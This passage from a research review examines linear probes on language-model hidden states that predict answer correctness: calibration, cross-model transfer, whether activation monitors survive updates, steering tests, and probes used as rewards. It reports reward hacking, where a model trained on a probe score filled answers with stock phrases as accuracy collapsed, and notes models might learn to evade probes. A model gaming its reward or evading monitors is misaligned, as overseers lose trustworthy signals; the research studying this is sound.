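A probe can rank answers well on a new dataset and still misclassify them. For Ministral 8B, the direction that Cencerrado and colleagues derived from TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.840 on questions about cities. With the threshold from TriviaQA, its accuracy was 0.500, as expected from giving every question the same label. An AUROC of 0.840 implies that some threshold achieves a balanced accuracy of at least 72%, so the TriviaQA threshold was wrong for this dataset.

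This happens when a change of subject moves all hidden states by roughly the same vector $\delta$. The score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \delta$$

Shifting every score by the same amount keeps the answers in the same order but can move some to the wrong side of a fixed threshold. For example, if correct answers score 1 and 2, incorrect ones score −1 and −2, and the threshold is 0, lowering every score by 3 causes all four answers to be rejected, although the AUROC is still 1.

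Probabilities also depend on how many answers are correct. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data where a share $\pi$ of the answers is correct, and on new data the share is $\pi'$. If correct and incorrect answers otherwise look the same as before, the odds change by a constant factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the share of correct answers drops from 80% to 40%, an answer that scores 0.9 has only a 60% chance of being right. The ranking of the answers is again unchanged.

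A small labeled sample from the new setting is enough to estimate a single constant like this. Correcting for the constant doesn't help if the direction no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, as on GSM8K. The correction is unnecessary when selecting among answers to the same question, but a system that uses one threshold for several subjects needs it. Pooling those subjects can also lower AUROC, even if the ranking within each is good.

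Some apparent failures of transfer may therefore be threshold problems. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measures transfer by the accuracy of an unchanged probe, so the probes for Gemma and Qwen could still rank answers usefully despite their accuracy deficits. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B was well calibrated on three other factual datasets, but a good AUROC is not evidence of good calibration.

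### Moving a score to another model

A probe trained on one model can't simply be used on another. Its weights may not fit, since Qwen3-4B's hidden states have 2,560 numbers and Llama 3.1 8B's have 4,096. The models may also have different numbers of layers, so layer 20 of one may have no exact match in the other.

Two models having hidden states of the same size doesn't make a probe transferable between them, because the axes have no fixed meaning. Apart from some details of normalisation, rotating all of a model's hidden states by a matrix $Q$ and adjusting its weights to compensate would leave its outputs unchanged. The old probe, however, would compute $w \cdot Qh$ instead of $w \cdot h$. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so the new score would be close to noise. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box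 Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) found that probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B performed at chance, even though the models have the same width and number of layers.

The usual solution is to train a new probe, which requires new labeled answers. Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their six models, so their results show that the training method works for several models, but not that a single probe works across them.

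The alternative is to keep one model and its probe and run other models' answers through them, so the hidden-state axes stay the same. Rathmayr and colleagues score answers from six models this way, and Clue reranks some models' solutions using the hidden states of others. However, the hidden states reflect the knowledge stored in the model that reads the answer, which may differ from that in the model that wrote the answer.

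#### Shared reference points

Bakker and Louizos replace the axes with distances to shared examples. Every model processes the same 300 anchor questions $a_1, \dots, a_{300}$. For a new input $x$, the hidden states of all layers, joined into one vector $g(x)$, give 300 features:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}$$

Each feature is the angle between the input and one of 300 anchors. Angles don't change under rotation, and their number doesn't depend on the model's size, so a probe trained on one model's angles can run on another's without new labels.

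In a test on MATH with four models, probes predicted from the first 128 tokens whether a solution would be correct. An ordinary probe trained on the target model had an AUROC of 0.779, and a probe on angles had 0.818. A probe on angles trained on another model reached 0.780, about the same as the ordinary probe trained on the target. But with GPT-OSS-20B as the target, the transferred probe was near chance at 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. A user without labels for the target model would have no warning of such a failure.

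Angles also helped when the dataset changed. With the same model, moving from MATH to GSM8K gave an AUROC of 0.630 for the ordinary probe and 0.753 for angles. Changing both the model and the dataset gave 0.705.

Part of this transfer probably comes from question difficulty, which different models share. The study doesn't report within-question AUROC, and other tests of early signals found little that distinguishes solutions to the same problem. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its probes predicted one model's correctness from another model's hidden states for the question. For mathematics, they did as well as probes trained on the first model's own states, and for factual questions they did so for two of three models. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

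On factual questions where two models disagreed, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness roughly 5% better than the other model's did. In mathematics, they still had no advantage. The factual gap may overstate the benefit of using a model's own states, because one model is right on these questions exactly when the other is wrong, so any signal of one model's success predicts the other's failure. Even so, the gap suggests that hidden states contain some information about what a particular model knows, which a fixed reading model would miss.

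#### Updates to the same model

Changing a model's weights can also make a probe outdated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing the weights at lower precision mostly left safety probes intact, while fine-tuning often made them worse, though the effect varied widely between probes. The signal was usually still present after fine-tuning but no longer lined up with the old probe's direction. Realigning the hidden states without labels sometimes fixed this. When it didn't, the probe had to be retrained. The drop in performance goes unnoticed unless someone tests the probe again after the update.

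## Experiments that alter the model or optimise the score

A probe can predict mistakes from information that does not cause them. Suppose a model makes more arithmetic errors on longer numbers, and its hidden states encode how long the numbers are. A probe can predict errors from the encoded length, but changing that encoding would not correct the arithmetic. Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing its hidden states along that direction and letting it continue generating.

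Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, and removal deletes the component along it. For a direction $u$ of length 1,

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha u, \qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

For example, if $h$ = (3, 4), $u$ = (1, 0) and $\alpha$ = 2, steering gives (5, 4) and removal gives (0, 4).

Steering along a linear probe's weights always raises the probe's score at that layer, and the residual stream carries the added vector to later layers, so a change in the score proves little. The test is whether steering changes the model's output more than adding a random vector of the same length does.

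### Suppressing individual features

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied published sparse autoencoders to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on MMLU questions. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities for the four options, which is low when one option gets nearly all the probability.

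They then looked for features that were more active in confident wrong answers or uncertain correct answers than in confident correct ones. "Incorrectness" features were more active only in the confident wrong answers, "uncertainty" features only in the uncertain correct answers, and "confounded" features in both.

Suppressing a feature meant subtracting its contribution from the hidden state at the last token. In Llama, 68% of the 137 incorrectness features tested had almost no effect on accuracy when suppressed one at a time, and the mean change was −0.03 percentage points. Suppressing a single uncertainty feature in layer 31 lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. Suppressing 55 confounded features together, chosen on separate questions, raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0%, while suppressing random features gave 62.0%. For Gemma, the gain was only 0.2 points. Llama's entropy also fell by 75%,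 so the model became far more confident but only slightly more accurate.

Three confounded features from Llama's layer 18 predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. Answering only the 53% of questions with the highest predicted chance of success raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. But output entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.805, so the three features are a compact signal but do not improve on entropy.

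The study is weak evidence that a feature can predict correctness without the model using it. The incorrectness features had little effect on the output, but they were also near chance as predictors, while the features that predicted correctness did affect the output. The incorrectness category is also fragile. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, and only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that category when they divided confident from uncertain answers at the median. Suppressing one feature at a time can also miss the effects of features that compensate for each other.

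Large effects also need careful interpretation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features chosen for their large effects often just reconstruct one dominant component of the hidden state, and that they vary with the random seed used to train the autoencoder.

### Steering and removing directions

Tests of directions that predict correctness well are more informative. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target, with explicit backtracking. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted the final answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers steered the model along probe directions, differences between average states, and vectors trained to make correct answers more likely. When they steered attention heads on 256 test problems, no setting corrected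 more than five answers, and the two that corrected five also made three and four correct answers wrong, respectively.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a similar result for seven ways of choosing a direction, including one trained by reinforcement learning. The outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently raised the success rate on new questions.

Steering can also make answers worse. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tested code models that gradually fill in a partly blank text. For one of them, DiffuCoder-7B, a probe separated passing from failing programs for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.842, though on only 19 problems. In a steering test, 43.3% of programs passed without intervention and 42.9% with random directions. Steering towards "pass" lowered the pass rate to 38.8% and steering towards "fail"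 lowered it to 29.8%, so the direction does affect the output. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail verdict is too coarse to repair a program. One faulty program needs a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm, and the same vector can't supply both.

In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) fixed the plan for their steering test in advance. Their probe predicts from the prompt how long Qwen3.5-4B will reason, so it measures difficulty rather than correctness. On 60 problems, they shifted the prompt's hidden states at layer 15 by two standard deviations in either direction. The probe's predictions from later layers moved by 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, or about 20%. Actual reasoning length hardly differed between the two conditions (95% interval −9% to +12%). If reasoning length had followed the probe, the difference would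 have been 30% to 45%. The test covered only one layer and one strength, and the probe's information is spread over 20 to 50 dimensions, so a broader intervention might still have an effect.

Removal gave a similar result when models judged whether statements were true. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models accepted 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs as true, compared with 3% to 6% normally. The scores of truth probes also shifted towards true, but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Another probe, at the position of the answer, correlated strongly with the models' answers (0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is less certain about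 the mechanism than about the effect, and the results cover only linear probes.

A null result means little if the intervention could not have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first checked whether steering at the answer position could change the answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so the paper drew no conclusion from the experiment. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes a steering test in which the model gave no truthful answers even before steering, so the test could only have detected an increase.

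Some directions work for both prediction and control. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* describes a direction that separates deceptive from honest answers in the same scenario, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 in four models. Adding it pushes a model to tell the truth even when the prompt instructs it to lie. Ravulapalli and Chadha's *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that steering guided by a probe can repair some errors about which items in a prompt belong together. In both cases, the model may already have the right answer available, so steering only has to change which answer it gives. Adding a single vector is unlikely to fix a failed calculation, because the calculation has to be done again.

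### Selecting the highest score

A direction that the model doesn't use can still help choose among its answers, because selection only requires scores to correlate with correctness among the answers the model already generates.

With more samples, however, the highest score is more likely to be a scoring error, as may have happened with LiLaVe. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are wrong but get the highest possible score. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is 4% with four samples and 47% with 64.

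Best-of-N selection can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as before, but training on the score has no such fixed limit. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and after many steps the model may mostly write answers that it would almost never have written before. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem that a reward model can fit its training data well and still give high scores to poor answers once a model optimises against it. Good results in selection therefore do not justify using the same score as a training target.

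### A probe as the reward

The most direct test is in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project report for a Stanford course. The students gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, arithmetic puzzles that ask for an equation using three or four given numbers once each to reach a target. A program can check the equation exactly. After ordinary reinforcement learning with this checker, a linear probe at the end of the reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

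They then trained for 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward, in place of the checker's. One run started from the model already trained with the checker and the other from an earlier version. The table gives the average scores from the probe and from the checker, which gives 1 to a correct answer and 0.1 to a readable wrong one.

| Training step | Run 1: probe | Run 1: checker | Run 2: probe | Run 2: checker |
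|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, the checker's score fell by 25 points, the figure given in the report's abstract. A separate test of the trained model showed a larger drop in accuracy, from 55.0% to 23.6%. In the second run, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. Both scores rose for the first 20 steps of the first run, so nothing looked wrong during that time.

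In the probe's training data, correct solutions tended to contain phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of such phrases. Every answer from run 2 contained at least three kinds, compared with 15% of answers from the checker-trained model, but in run 2 the phrases no longer had any real connection with correctness. One answer from run 2 proposed (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) for a target of 25, although the result is 84.

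The report also argues that training gave the probe's direction control over the output. Steering along that direction had no clear effect before training. After training, at one of three strengths, it gave accuracy 8 points higher than steering along a random direction. Most of that gap arose because the random direction lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%. With roughly 100 test cases, these differences could easily be due to chance.

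#### More limited uses

Two safer designs kept the checker in the reward. The first multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1 whatever the probe's score. Accuracy on the first equation in each answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training with the checker alone. The second used the probe to pick four of every eight answers for training, with the checker still providing the reward, and reached 59.8%. Neither gain was significant when the analysis counted each problem once.

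A third design, which the students did not test, subtracts the average probe score of the other answers to the same problem from the checker's reward. An answer can't change this average, so in theory the design can reduce noise without rewarding a high probe score.

These designs avoided the collapse, but they offer little help on tasks without a reliable checker, where a probe would be most attractive as a reward. The experiment also covers only one task, one training algorithm and one small model. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the selection test with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but did not repeat the training on the probe's score.

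### Published work on internal rewards

A larger study by the company Goodfire shows that using probes as rewards doesn't always lead to collapse. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. Two probes find doubtful claims. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and two other probes score its retractions and corrections.

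After 360 training steps, the complete system had reduced false claims by 58%, as measured with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. Of this reduction, 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the text, which made later statements more accurate. The untrained model with the same monitoring reduced false claims by roughly 31% in total, so much of the benefit doesn't depend on training. The trained model made about as many claims as before and did about as well on standard tests, though its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so its consistent mistakes could affect both the rewards and the evaluation.

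The two studies may have reached opposite results because they took hidden states from different models. Prasad and colleagues always computed the reward from the original model's hidden states, while the students regularly replaced the model that supplied theirs with the latest trained version. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the hidden states for the same answer can differ markedly between training steps, which could make a fixed probe unreliable. However, training doesn't always have that effect, since Goodfire's probes selected corrections about equally well from the trained model's hidden states. Keeping the original model also might not have prevented the students' collapse, because the stock phrases would have affected its hidden states too.

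Goodfire also multiplied the probe's score by ratings of whether a correction was readable and on topic. This blocks some ways of raising the score without improving the answer, although a readable correction can still be false. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) trains a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. It likewise keeps the scorer fixed and reports that the reward was effective, but it uses attention features instead of hidden states.

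Such rewards are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,000. They warn that the model might still learn to evade the probes with more training. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to state its probe's scores carried less of this risk, because the scores were computed in advance and the model could not raise them by changing its answers.
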